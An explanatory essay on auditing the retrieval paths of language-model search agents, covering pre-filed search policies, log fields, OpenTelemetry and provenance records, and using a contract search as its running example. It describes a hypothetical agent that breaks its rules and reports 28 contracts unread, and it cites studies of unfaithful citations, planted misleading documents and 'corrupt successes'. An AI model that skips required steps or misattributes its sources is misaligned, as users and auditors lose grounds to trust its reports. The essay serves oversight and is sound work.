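# Auditing the retrieval paths of language-model agents through documents and knowledge graphs

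## What a retrieval path is and what an audit asks of it

A search agent is a language model that queries a search engine or a database, reads the results, and decides over several turns whether to search again or answer. Companies sell such agents as "deep research" products. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often run more than 20 searches for a single question. The retrieval path is the ordered record of one run: its queries, the result lists, the documents the agent opened and the point at which it stopped. Auditing the path means checking whether the agent had good grounds for going where it went and stopping where it stopped, which is separate from checking whether its answer was right.

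### The agent's loop

Suppose a company holds 12,000 supplier contracts and wants to know which of them allow termination without notice. By this, its lawyers mean a clause that lets the company end the contract at once and for any reason. Clauses that permit immediate termination only after a breach or an insolvency do not count, but they are far more common, so a plain search for "immediate termination" returns mostly the wrong contracts.

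The company asks an agent the question. The agent writes a line or two of reasoning, perhaps that the clause may read "with immediate effect", and sends a first query. The search engine ranks the contracts, and the software around the model passes it the top results, say 20 titles with short excerpts. The agent opens one of the 20, reads the termination clause and notes what it found. That clause uses the word "forthwith", which becomes the next query. The run ends when the agent writes an answer instead of another query.

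*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop its standard form. Its agent used Wikipedia through three actions: search for a page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. Between actions the agent wrote "thoughts", which change nothing outside the model but become part of the text it uses to decide its next step. Current products work in much the same way. OpenAI documents three actions for its web search tool: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page.

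Agents differ more in how they take notes. *CORE* (2026) distinguishes agents that append every result to one growing history from those that retain results differently, for instance by rebuilding their working text around a running report. In *QUEST* (2026), once the history fills a set share of the available space, a condenser model compresses all of it into a summary of what is known, what is uncertain and what still has to be verified. A contract that the agent read at turn 3 may therefore be missing from its working text by turn 20, although the record of the run still contains it.

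Chen and colleagues write a run of T turns as

H_T = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τ_T, a_T)

where τ is the reasoning text at each turn, a the action and o the observation, meaning whatever the search tool returned. The last turn has no observation because its action is the answer. At each turn the model draws its reasoning and action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

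τ_t, a_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1})

Because the model samples its output, the same history can lead to different next steps. Researchers also call π a policy, but it describes the model's own tendency to act. In an audit, a search policy is a set of rules that people fix before the run. The retrieval path is what remains when the τ's are removed. The trace is the stored record, which may also include the reasoning text.

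Earlier systems had no such loop. In the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software sends the user's question to the search engine once and gives the top passages to the model, which answers from them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish the two kinds of system by whether the designer sets the control flow in advance or the model decides it during the run. A designer can also schedule several rounds of search, so repeated searching alone does not separate them. The loop gives the model a chance to recover from a bad first query, which a single retrieval does not. An auditor can read the steps of a fixed pipeline in its code, but an agent may take a new path every time it runs.

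### From retrieved to cited

People say that an agent "used" a document when they might mean any of five things.

*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes retrieval, exposure and inspection. The search engine *retrieves* a contract when it places it among its top results for a query. The contract is *exposed* when it appears in a result list that the model receives. In the system studied in *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), the engine returned 50 passages for each query, but the agent saw at most 10. *Inspection* is the agent's attempt to open or query a particular document. Li and Zhao count failed attempts too, so an inspection does not establish that the agent obtained any evidence. They separate exposure from inspection because agents often leave the right paper unopened after it has appeared in their results.

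*Reliance* is causal, meaning that an agent relied on a document if the run would have gone differently without it. The document may supply the answer or only steer the search, as in a case that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe. Their agent had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. An early passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party, so it was not enough on its own to answer the question. The agent used her name in its next query, which led it to the passage that gave her party.

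A *citation* is a mark in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Most citation checks test only for support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that this can be insufficient. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then copied four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the document with the planted words in 9 to 15% of cases. The model had only 7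 billion parameters, so the rate may not hold for larger models.

Even when every candidate source is sound, the model must still choose which to cite. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, study pairs of pages that support the same fact and could each be properly cited. They do not infer from the citation which page the model depended on. A model may also visit relevant pages without citing them. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four.

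Not every document goes through all five in order. An agent can open a contract without any result list if it found the contract's number in another contract, and it can cite a contract after seeing only an excerpt.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents in a collection that a search has found, so it depends on which of the five "found" refers to. If 30 contracts qualify, and 27 of them appeared in result lists but the agent opened only 24, recall is 0.9 by exposure and 0.8 by inspection. Chen and colleagues count every relevant document that the agent's searches retrieved. They can calculate recall because their benchmark includes a list of the relevant documents, whereas the company has no such list and doesn't know the number to divide by.

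### Two runs with the same answer

Suppose that 30 of the 12,000 contracts do allow termination without notice, and that two runs both return exactly those 30.

The company has set rules for the agent in advance. The agent must search for six listed wordings of the clause, open every contract whose excerpt does not rule out the clause, and read the clause together with any later amendment. Before it stops, it must check a random sample of the unopened contracts that is large enough to keep the likely number of missed contracts within the company's chosen limit.

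In the careful run, the agent does all this. It opens 85 contracts and finds that 30 qualify, all written on the same 2019 template for logistics suppliers. It finds nothing new in the sample and then answers.

The lucky run sends one query, which returns three contracts on the 2019 template near the top of the results. The agent opens two of them, finds the clause in both, searches for the template by name, and reports all 30 contracts that use it. It has not read the other 28, looked for amendments, or searched for the clause outside the template.

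The lucky run's inference had some basis, since a shared template is evidence of shared clauses. But if one supplier had negotiated a side letter with 60 days' notice, the lucky run would still have reported that contract, while the careful run would have read the letter and excluded it. The lucky run would also have missed a second template that contained the same clause in other words, which the careful run had a fair chance of finding.

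An agent can take the same shortcut in a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities joined by named relations and stored as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). The company's graph might hold the triples (contract 4417, follows, 2019 logistics template) and (2019 logistics template, contains, no-notice clause). Triples that share an entity form a path, and an agent that follows the path from the contract to the template to the clause makes the lucky run's inference in two steps. Even if both triples are true, the conclusion can be false if there is a side letter that nobody entered in the graph. Most of the vocabulary carries over. Asking for an entity's relations is a query, the relations returned are a result list, and moving to a neighbouring entity is an inspection. One difference, as Tang and colleagues point out, is that whoever builds such a structure fixes the routes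 a search can follow before anyone asks a question.

### What an audit asks

The two runs gave identical answers, so any difference between them must be in their paths. The auditor therefore first needs a record of what each agent did. If the company kept only the final lists, nobody could tell that one agent had opened 85 contracts and the other had opened two.

An auditor who has a record of the path can check whether it followed the rules set beforehand. The lucky run broke nearly all of them. If the company had written no rules, the auditor would have only their own view of good practice to support the complaint that the agent should have looked at amendments.

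An audit checks whether each step was justified by what the agent had already seen. The answer can differ between steps of the same run. After reading two contracts on the 2019 template, the agent had reason to search for others, but not to report 28 contracts without reading them.

It is harder to establish whether the documents changed the answer, because the model may have known or guessed it before searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Without any search tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models did search, more than half of their queries started from their own hypotheses rather than from anything they had retrieved. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) checks whether the model names the right answer before any retrieved text contains it. A model can rely less on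 memory for private contracts than for the public web, but it could still guess an answer from its general idea of how supplier contracts read, then open documents only to confirm the guess.

Because the model samples its steps, a rerun of the lucky agent might begin with "forthwith", land on a different template and report a different list. Variation alone is not a fault, since two careful runs may take the six wordings in different orders and still end with the same contracts.

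The last thing to audit is the agent's decision to stop searching. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants misleading documents among the search results, contains a clear failure at this step. The agent had to find a code name. Two searches returned the same five documents, which were a false summary and four records compatible with both "Blue Heron" and "Silver Larch". The agent then stopped and wrongly answered "Silver Larch". Without the false summary, it searched four times and answered "Blue Heron". The lucky run stopped in a similar position, since everything it had read was as compatible with 300 qualifying contracts as with 30.

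A path is *justified* if it keeps to its policy, its steps follow from what the agent had seen, and its stop is warranted. A path is *arbitrary* if nothing in the policy or the evidence favours it over other paths that could have led to a different answer. The careful run is justified, as would be many other runs that differ from it in detail. The lucky run is arbitrary because, when the agent settled on the template, it could as easily have opened the remaining contracts or tried another wording. The rules required these steps, and nothing the agent had read favoured skipping them. Many real paths will fall between the two definitions, such as one that breaks a rule for a good reason the agent found along the way.

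Neither definition depends on whether the documents changed the answer, and this is deliberate. An agent could follow every rule and read every contract it should, then give the same answer it would have given without reading them. Its path would be justified even though its answer did not depend on that path.

A correct answer does not settle any of these questions. Li and Zhao's scheme classifies an accepted answer as correct even if the search never reached the right paper. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark errors in 2,790 runs, counting only mistaken, unsupported or premature judgements that affected the route to the answer. They found at least one such error in 36.9% of the successful runs. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state but breaks mandatory rules. *From Confident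 Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found procedural violations in between 27 and 78% of the reported successes on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Those agents were not searching archives, so the percentages do not apply to the contracts, but the category of corrupt success does, and it includes the lucky run.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the path was bad. A random sample can miss the one contract that mattered, and a contract can be misfiled. The company also can't check the answer directly, because it needed the agent to find the list of 30 in the first place.

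## Search policies written before the search

The auditor can hold the lucky run to the company's rules because the company wrote them before the run. Rules written afterwards are much less useful, because the company can fit them to the list it prefers. A manager who thinks 30 contracts is too many can narrow the definition of the clause, or run the agent again with a different prompt if 30 seems too few. Either choice may look reasonable by itself. A policy fixed before the run prevents such choices, or at least makes it clear that they are changes to the policy.

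Systematic reviewers and litigators already search from written plans, and both have records of what happens when people depart from them.

### Registered protocols in systematic reviews

A systematic review aims to find and assess all the research on a question by a stated method. Reviewers commonly write a protocol first and file it in a public registry such as PROSPERO. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 items to report about the search. The items include the name of every database, the reasons for limits such as language or date, the date of the last search, the number of records from each source, and each search strategy, pasted in "exactly as run". The checklist covers reporting rather than conduct, but reviewers can also use it when they write the protocol.

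A registered plan lets outsiders see changes they would otherwise miss. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Reporting and Transparency in Published Protocols and Publications*, checked 35 umbrella reviews, which summarise existing systematic reviews, against their protocols. The search strategy differed in 26 of them. In 21 of those, the difference concerned where the reviewers had searched, and only three of the 21 disclosed it. Zhao and colleagues also counted it as a difference when one document described a step fully and the other barely mentioned it, so some of these differences may be gaps in the write-up. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with 29 of 129 reviews of a light therapy departing from their protocols. The most common change, made in 14 reviews, was searching an unplanned database.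 An extra database may well improve a review, but readers who know it was unplanned can ask why the reviewers added it.

*Complement-amplified thrombotic microangiopathy in systemic lupus erythematosus and lupus nephritis* (2026), a review of a rare clotting complication of lupus, compares its registered protocol with its search files, as an auditor would. The protocol listed a Chinese database, CNKI, but the reviewers could find no export, search history or screening log for it, so they left it out and reported the omission. They also disclosed that their exports from the other databases dated from 17 March 2026, although the registered start date was 29 May. The protocol therefore could not have constrained the search, which came first. Establishing that the CNKI records were missing and that the search was early required dated files as well as the protocol.

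Reviewers have begun to extend these habits to AI. Flemyng and colleagues (2025) wrote a joint position statement for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, and three partner organisations. They ask reviewers to decide on any use of AI while writing the protocol, and to record in it the tool, its version, the date, its purpose, any special settings, the reasons for trusting it in that review, and its known limitations. They also ask reviewers to publish prompts and outputs in the finished review where practical.

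The statement supports RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI in evidence synthesis. Its third paper, released in March 2026, rates types of tools by task. According to the tables that Cochrane reproduces, agents that devise and run their own searches are acceptable for a first look at the literature, with human guidance at each stage, but reviewers should not use them for formal evidence retrieval. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and Lenkewitz, 2026) gives the requirements for narrower uses. A person must check any search query that generative AI has translated. If AI screens the records for relevance, the reviewers must validate it within their own review. These ratings describe tools as of February 2026, so they may already be too strict for current agents. Still, a company that lets an agent conduct the whole search is doing something that these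 reviewers do not yet accept in their own work.

### Agreed protocols in litigation

During discovery in American civil litigation, each side hands over documents that the other has requested. When a party holds millions of files, the lawyers often agree on a search protocol, which the court may turn into an order. The protocol can list search terms and set conditions for technology-assisted review (TAR), which traditionally means software that learns from documents lawyers have labelled and ranks the rest by likely relevance.

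In *Watters v. RealPage, Inc.* (2025), a federal court in Tennessee held a defendant, Sares Regis, to a protocol of this kind. Sares Regis had requested the TAR protocol and then missed two deadlines. It offered the plaintiffs three alternatives, one of which was to hand over more than 6 million documents that matched the search terms, without reviewing them for relevance. The court ordered Sares Regis to continue under the protocol, do the review itself and finish in 12 days. It based the order partly on the protocol and partly on a party's ordinary duty to review its own documents.

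A protocol can also limit what the other side learns. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, described in ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), LinkedIn filtered its files with 25 search strings and passed what remained to a generative AI tool. The tool made the final decisions on relevance, and people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate, the number of human reviewers and the estimated elusion (the share of discarded documents that were relevant). Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request because the parties' order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review (TAR), which it had done. To get more, the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that they had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents.

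In another case, *James v. Cerebras*, the parties had agreed to exchange nearly all the figures that the LinkedIn plaintiffs could not obtain. Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* (2026) reports that their protocol also requires audit trails and disclosure of the prompts, with marked-up copies whenever a prompt changes. Judge Beeler's reasoning concerns opponents in a lawsuit and would not stop a company from inspecting its own agent. But a company that buys its agent from a vendor may need to include the auditor's access to records in the contract before the first search.

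### Choices that people can tune

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) applies the same reasoning to behavioural experiments on language models. Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need it because researchers can change so much of the design so cheaply. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, in 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher who reported only some of the combinations could have concluded that models anchor as people do, do not anchor, or show the reverse effect.

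Vaccaro's list of tunable choices runs from picking the model to reporting the results. Several apply directly to a search agent:

- the model's version and sampling settings
- the budget of tokens, turns and time
- whether the agent keeps its memory between attempts
- the tools it may use
- the wording of the prompt
- which retrieved documents reach the model
- when to retry a failed run
- which runs to report

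Where an experiment involves retrieval, Vaccaro also asks for a description of the retrieval mechanism, the document collection and any filtering or ranking. The items on statistical tests matter less to a company that only wants a list of contracts, but the budget matters a good deal, because the final count will tend to rise if the company allows more turns only when the list looks short.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, economists who saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because people can run many versions and discard all but one without leaving a trace. The reply seems right for search agents too, since a company could easily run an agent five times and keep the answer it liked, but would rarely pay lawyers to read the archive that many times.

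A dishonest user could still experiment first and file the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires users to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. They can lie, but lying is riskier when others hold the raw outputs.

### A policy for the contract search

The policy below puts the company's rules in a form that an auditor could use. It keeps the requirements that the careful run met and adds the settings, the graph, and rules for handling ties and deviations. The company dates and files the policy before the run.

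| Subject | Rule | Check on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Use the filed model version, prompt and tools, with at most 400 turns. The first completed run counts. Keep a record of every run, including abandoned ones. | Compare the run's settings with the filed copy. Count the runs and confirm which one supplied the answer. |
| Sources | Search only the contract archive and the company's graph, as they stood on the filing date. | Every call goes to one of the two, and the version of each matches. |
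| Listed queries | Search for all six wordings. Page through each result list until a full page of 20 contains nothing that the opening rule requires the agent to open. | All six wordings appear as queries. The last page of each list contains nothing to open. |
| Added queries | If an opened contract words the clause differently, or names a template that contains it, search for that wording or template too. | The words of each added query occur in a contract that the agent opened earlier. |
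| Opening | Open every contract in the results unless its excerpt shows a right limited to breach or insolvency. Record the words that exclude it. Open all amendments and side letters to each opened contract. | Each unopened contract in the results has excluding words on record, and they occur in its excerpt. Each amendment listed in the archive has an opening. |
| Ranking of sources | A later signed amendment outranks the contract, and the contract outranks its template. Report no contract on the strength of a template or a triple alone. | The agent obtained the text of every contract it reported, and of its amendments. |
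| Graph | Follow only the relations "follows", "contains" and "amended by", in either direction, for at most two steps from an opened contract. | List the relations used and count the steps. |
| Ties | If two contracts have the same search score, open the one with the lower contract number first. | Compare the order of opening with the scores and numbers. |
| Stopping | Stop when nothing remains to search or open under these rules, and a random sample of unopened contracts, of the filed size, contains no qualifying contract. If it contains one, apply the rule on added queries and draw again. | The answer comes after the last sample. The filed random seed reproduces the draw. |
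| Deviations | Before departing from a rule, record the turn, the rule, the change, the reason and the likely effect on the list. | Every failed check has an entry from before the departure. |

The last row adapts the amendment log in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (2026), a protocol for a systematic review. For each amendment, the log will list the date, the section affected, the nature of the change, the rationale and the expected impact on the findings.

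Software can run most of these checks, but two of them also need a human reader. A program can confirm that the words "upon material breach" occur in an excerpt, but a lawyer must decide whether they exclude the contract. A program can also trace an added query to an opened contract, but it cannot easily detect whether the agent read a new wording and failed to search for it.

The rule on ties matters if the agent reaches 400 turns with contracts still unopened, because the order then affects which contracts it reads. Although a contract's number has no bearing on its contents, the rule prevents anyone from choosing an order after seeing the results each one produces.

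Under these checks, the lucky run's search for the 2019 template passes as an added query. The run fails the check on listed queries because it sent at most one of the six. It also fails the ranking rule 28 times, once for each contract it reported without reading. Its log contains no sample and no recorded deviation. An auditor can establish all of this without knowing whether any of the 30 contracts has a side letter.

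The company can enforce some rules without relying on the agent to follow them. It can withhold a web search tool, fix the model version and have the software reject any graph step beyond the second. Agents only partly follow rules stated in a prompt, so enforcing a rule is safer where possible. The log is then a check that the software worked.

### Plans that users can edit

Writing ten rules takes effort, and some products draft a plan for the user instead. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a plain-language question into a graph of operations, such as filtering documents with a language model or running code. The system shows the graph and pauses before executing any of it, so that the user can criticise the plan. Each operation also has its own notebook cell, where the user can read its prompt or code, run it alone and inspect its inputs and outputs.

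Google offers something similar in its Deep Research agents. *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that a user can review and change the agent's search plan before the agent starts. Developers can also switch off web access and confine the agent to their own data, which would enforce the company's rule on sources.

An auditor could check the agent's search against a saved, dated copy of the approved plan. The plan would probably be less specific than the table above, because a list of steps need not state which results the agent must open or when it may stop. The model also drafts the plan, and a user who only glances at it before approving it has given it little thought.

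Carnot also lets users make changes during a run. Russo and colleagues describe an analyst looking for product complaints who sees, after a few operations, that the filter reads only the ratings column and ignores the review text. The analyst corrects the filter's prompt, and Carnot continues from that point without repeating the earlier work. The change improves the filter, but the analyst made it after seeing results. An analyst who wanted fewer complaints could use the same control to adjust the filter until it returned none. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need every version of the prompt, with the time and reason for each change.

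### Fixing the rule for adapting

The main objection to writing a search policy in advance is that a fixed plan defeats the purpose of an agent. If the company already knew every wording of the clause, a short script could send the queries. In the first example, the agent found the word "forthwith" in a contract it had opened, and the lawyers might never have listed it.

The objection holds against a fixed list of steps, but it is much weaker against a policy that fixes how the agent may respond to what it finds. Vaccaro allows for experiments in stages if the researcher states the decision rules beforehand, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Courts do much the same with search terms. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that Judge Bates ordered the parties to develop their terms in rounds, which set the procedure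 before anyone knew the final terms. The party producing the documents had to report how many documents each term matched and set up a process for validating the results.

CESAR, Cochrane's trial of AI tools, has fixed rules for when to stop using a tool. The trial covers roughly 15 review updates and includes interim analyses. According to *Right tool, right job* (Flemyng, 2026), the researchers will stop using a tool for screening if its measured sensitivity, the share of relevant studies it keeps, is below 80%. They will also stop if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is below 95%, because the tool would then miss their target even on an optimistic reading of the data.

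In the contract policy, the rule on added queries does this work, and it would permit the search for "forthwith".

Such rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw. If 400 of the contracts turn out to be scanned images without searchable text, no rule in the table applies, so the agent must either ignore the scans or record a deviation and explain how it will read them. A rule to "search further wherever useful" would avoid deviations altogether, but then an auditor could never find a breach in the log. A narrow rule will produce more recorded deviations but also give the auditor more to check. That seems worthwhile for a search with legal consequences, though it may not be for a first look at the archive.

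### When the policy itself is poor

An agent can pass every check in the table and still miss half the contracts that matter. Judge Beeler found that LinkedIn had met its disclosure duty, but files containing none of the 25 search strings never reached the AI tool, and we can't tell from LinkedIn's compliance how many of them were relevant. The company's six wordings have the same weakness. If some contracts let it terminate "at will" and none of the six wordings retrieves them, the agent can follow the policy perfectly and never see them. The random sample would probably reveal the problem if there were 300 such contracts, but could easily miss it if there were only five.

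Thresholds fixed in advance may be poor too. Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on what is "good enough" for AI tools. CESAR's boundaries draw on a survey, the RAISE guidance and expert advice.

Systematic reviewers deal with part of this problem by having another specialist review the search strategy. *Searching for studies* (2024), a guide for the Campbell Collaboration, recommends doing this before submitting the protocol, because studies have found errors in the search strategies of many reviews. *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know* sets out a checklist for the task, called PRESS. The specialist uses it to ask whether the strategy matches the research question, whether its concepts are too broad or too narrow, and whether a NOT operator might exclude relevant records. A specialist who asked that last question about the contract policy would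 find a flaw in the opening rule. An excerpt may break off after "terminate immediately upon material breach" when the full sentence continues "or for any other reason". The agent would then exclude a qualifying contract, record the excluding words correctly and pass the check.

Even after review, the policy is one of several that competent lawyers might have written. Vaccaro considers this objection to preregistration and suggests committing to a set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. The company could have two lawyers write policies independently, then file both and run the agent under each. If both runs follow their policies exactly but one finds 30 contracts and the other 41, the company learns that its answer depends on how the lawyers chose to search.

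## What a log must record

Every check in the contract policy needs data from the log. To confirm that the agent had grounds for leaving a contract unopened, an auditor needs the excerpt that the agent saw, so the log must record that excerpt as well as the contract's number. The company should therefore choose both its rules and its log fields before the run, because nobody can reconstruct most of the logged data afterwards.

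### The fields and what depends on them

The table shows a log entry for two turns of the careful run. At turn 8 the agent had opened contract 4417 and read that the company may terminate "forthwith and for any reason". At turn 9 it searches for that wording, and at turn 10 it opens one of the results.

| Field | Entry for turns 9 and 10 | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
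| Model and prompt | Filed model version. Prompt file with hash 5e1c… | Whether the company ran the agent it had filed |
| Query | terminate forthwith | Whether the agent searched for every listed wording, and whether an added wording came from a contract it had read |
| Search settings | Keyword search, all dates, page 1, 20 results per page | Whether a filter hid contracts from the agent |
| Index version | Archive as of the filing date, 12,000 contracts | Whether a missed contract was there to find |
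| Full ranked list | 64 contracts. Top three, with scores: 4417 (14.2), 0932 (13.8), 7105 (13.1) | Whether the search engine missed a contract or the agent passed over it |
| Text shown to the model | Titles and excerpts of ranks 1 to 20. For 7105: "may terminate forthwith upon material breach" | Whether the agent saw a contract at all, and whether the excerpt justified leaving it closed |
| Documents opened | 0932 and its one amendment, both loaded in full | Whether the agent read the contracts it reported |
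| Text or hash as read | 0932: 9b41… Amendment: c07e… | Whether the file in the archive today is the one the agent read |
| Notes and deletions | Note: "0932 qualifies. Amendment changes prices only." The software replaced the text of 4417 with a two-line summary. | What the agent still had in its working text at a later step |
| Rule in force | Turn 9: added queries, source 4417. Turn 10: opening. | Whether the agent took the step under a rule or as a deviation |
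| Reason for stopping | None yet. The final entry names the stopping rule and the sample. | Whether the agent met the stopping rule, ran out of turns or simply answered |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, so an auditor can hash the archive's copy of contract 0932 and compare the result with the hash in the log. If the two match, the auditor is reading what the agent read. If they differ, the file has changed, and the auditor can't recover the old text from the hash, so logging a hash alone is enough only where the archive keeps earlier versions.

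A log needs separate fields for the ranked list and the text shown to the model because the agent may see only the top of the list. Suppose a qualifying contract ranks 34th for "terminate forthwith" and the agent never turns to page 2. The agent has broken the rule on paging, but it has not ignored a contract it saw. An auditor with only the full list could wrongly conclude that the agent overlooked the contract, and an auditor with only the first page could wrongly conclude that the search could not find it.

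If the company has frozen its archive and the search engine always returns the same results for the same query, settings and index version, an auditor can rebuild the full list of results by running the query again. The stored list is then useful for checking that the engine behaves as expected. For a web search, the stored list is the only record, because nobody outside the search company can restore last month's index.

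Software around the model can record most of these fields on its own. The model supplies the agent's notes, the rule it cites and its reason for stopping, so an auditor should check those against the other fields. For example, if the final entry gives "nothing left to open" as the reason, the auditor can check the ranked lists and the record of what the agent opened.

The log should also record failed attempts to open a document. If a contract failed to load, the company needs to know that before it accepts that the agent considered it. For a graph, the log should record the entity the agent asked about, the relations and neighbours returned, the direction of each step and the version of the graph. It should also record the source of each triple, because a triple is only as reliable as the document it came from.

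### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for monitoring data, so that one tool can read what another wrote. Its basic record is the span, which covers one timed operation such as a model call. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.40 of the project's conventions added a span for retrieval. In June 2026 the project moved everything about generative AI to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on 21 August the repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development". The field names can therefore change, so a company that adopts the conventions should keep a copy of the version it used.

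OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines two fields on the retrieval span, one for the query text and one for the retrieved documents, with at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The software records these fields only if a developer turns them on. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's main documentation, *Gen AI*, still showed both fields in late November, with a notice that they had moved. The retrieval span also identifies the data source, but it has no field for the index version, a document's text or hash, or whether the agent later opened the document.

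When an agent opens a contract, the log records this in a different span, the one for tool calls. That span normally names the tool, but its arguments and results are also opt-in. Without those fields, an auditor could still count how often each agent called the tool that opens contracts. The auditor could then tell the careful run from the lucky run, which opened two, but not which contracts either agent had read.

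With every optional field on, the log would contain the queries, ranked lists, tool results and messages sent to the model, in order. An auditor could compare the messages from one turn to the next to see what the software had removed. But OpenTelemetry allows implementations to truncate messages, so the company would have to check that its own did not. It would also need to add fields for the index version, the rule in force and the reason the search stopped. The existing "finish reasons" field records only why the model stopped generating text, for instance because it reached a length limit. The model can stop generating at every turn without ending the search.

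### Where, what and how agents log

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 90 studies of how researchers record, organise and analyse the runs of language-model agents. It compares logging methods by ten yes-or-no criteria, grouped under three headings.

*Where to log* distinguishes whole runs, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or other components. A record of the whole run links the 9th and 10th turns of the contract search to the same task, and a record of each call captures the query itself. Communication matters if the company's agent hands part of the archive to a second agent. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods capture such exchanges less consistently than local activity. A log of the main agent alone might contain a request to "check the logistics contracts" and a reply listing 30 of them,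 but not the second agent's retrieval path.

*What to log* gives five criteria for what a log should contain: the context of the run, the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning the agent exposed, and permissions. For a search, the inputs and results would include the query and whatever the tool returned. Existing logs commonly include inputs and results, but fewer include reasoning or permissions. None of the five criteria is specific to retrieval, so a log could meet them all and still omit the index version, or the 44 of 64 contracts that the engine ranked but did not show on page 1.

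*How to log* separates recording inside the agent's software from recording at its boundary, for example at a gateway through which every tool call passes. Internal recording captures more of the agent's context. Boundary recording catches activity that internal recording misses, but someone has to work out which agent and which turn caused it. Few of the methods reviewed combine the two. The company could do both with little extra work, because its contract archive can keep its own list of files served. If the agent's log lists 85 openings and the archive's list shows 60 files served, one of the records is wrong.

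Wang and colleagues also warn that the same field can mean different things in different logs, even when the logs share a format. Two products might both fill a field called "retrieved documents", one with all 64 ranked contracts and the other with only the 20 it showed the model. An auditor who computed recall from that field would measure different things for the two products.

### Linking conclusions to evidence

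A log in time order is awkward to audit, because an auditor usually starts from a conclusion, such as "contract 0932 qualifies", and works back to its grounds. Provenance models record the links between the two. The best known is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a contract or a note. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as reading the contract. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

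PROV joins these with named relations. The reading at turn 10 *used* contract 0932, the agent's note *was generated by* that reading, and the final list *was derived from* the note. The search agent *acted on behalf of* the company. An auditor can follow these relations backwards from any contract in the final list. For 28 of the 30 contracts in the lucky run, they would lead to the template and a result list, but not to a reading of the contract.

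PROV supplies a vocabulary, but users must decide which events to record and in how much detail. Its relation "used" does not imply reliance, since an activity can use a document that does not affect its output. "Was derived from" is a stronger claim. If software automatically records the answer as derived from every opened contract, the log will contain claims of influence that nobody has tested. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues (2025), extends PROV to the interactions of AI agents within larger workflows.

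*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) treats provenance and monitoring systems as the layer that captures records, and adds a layer for reviewing them. Its program runs beside an unmodified agent and keeps an exact copy of the session transcript. Fixed rules then turn the transcript into trace records that preserve each message, tool call and result in order. The program also records when a row is unfamiliar or missing.

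A second agent, the tracer, builds a graph from the trace records. It groups each tool call and its result into an "evidence node", and groups related evidence nodes into phases of work, such as inspection or validation. It also links the nodes with six relations. For instance, a file *informs* an analysis, a result is *checked by* a test, and a finding *supports* a claim. The reviewer can follow these links from a claim in the answer to the evidence and open the original record.

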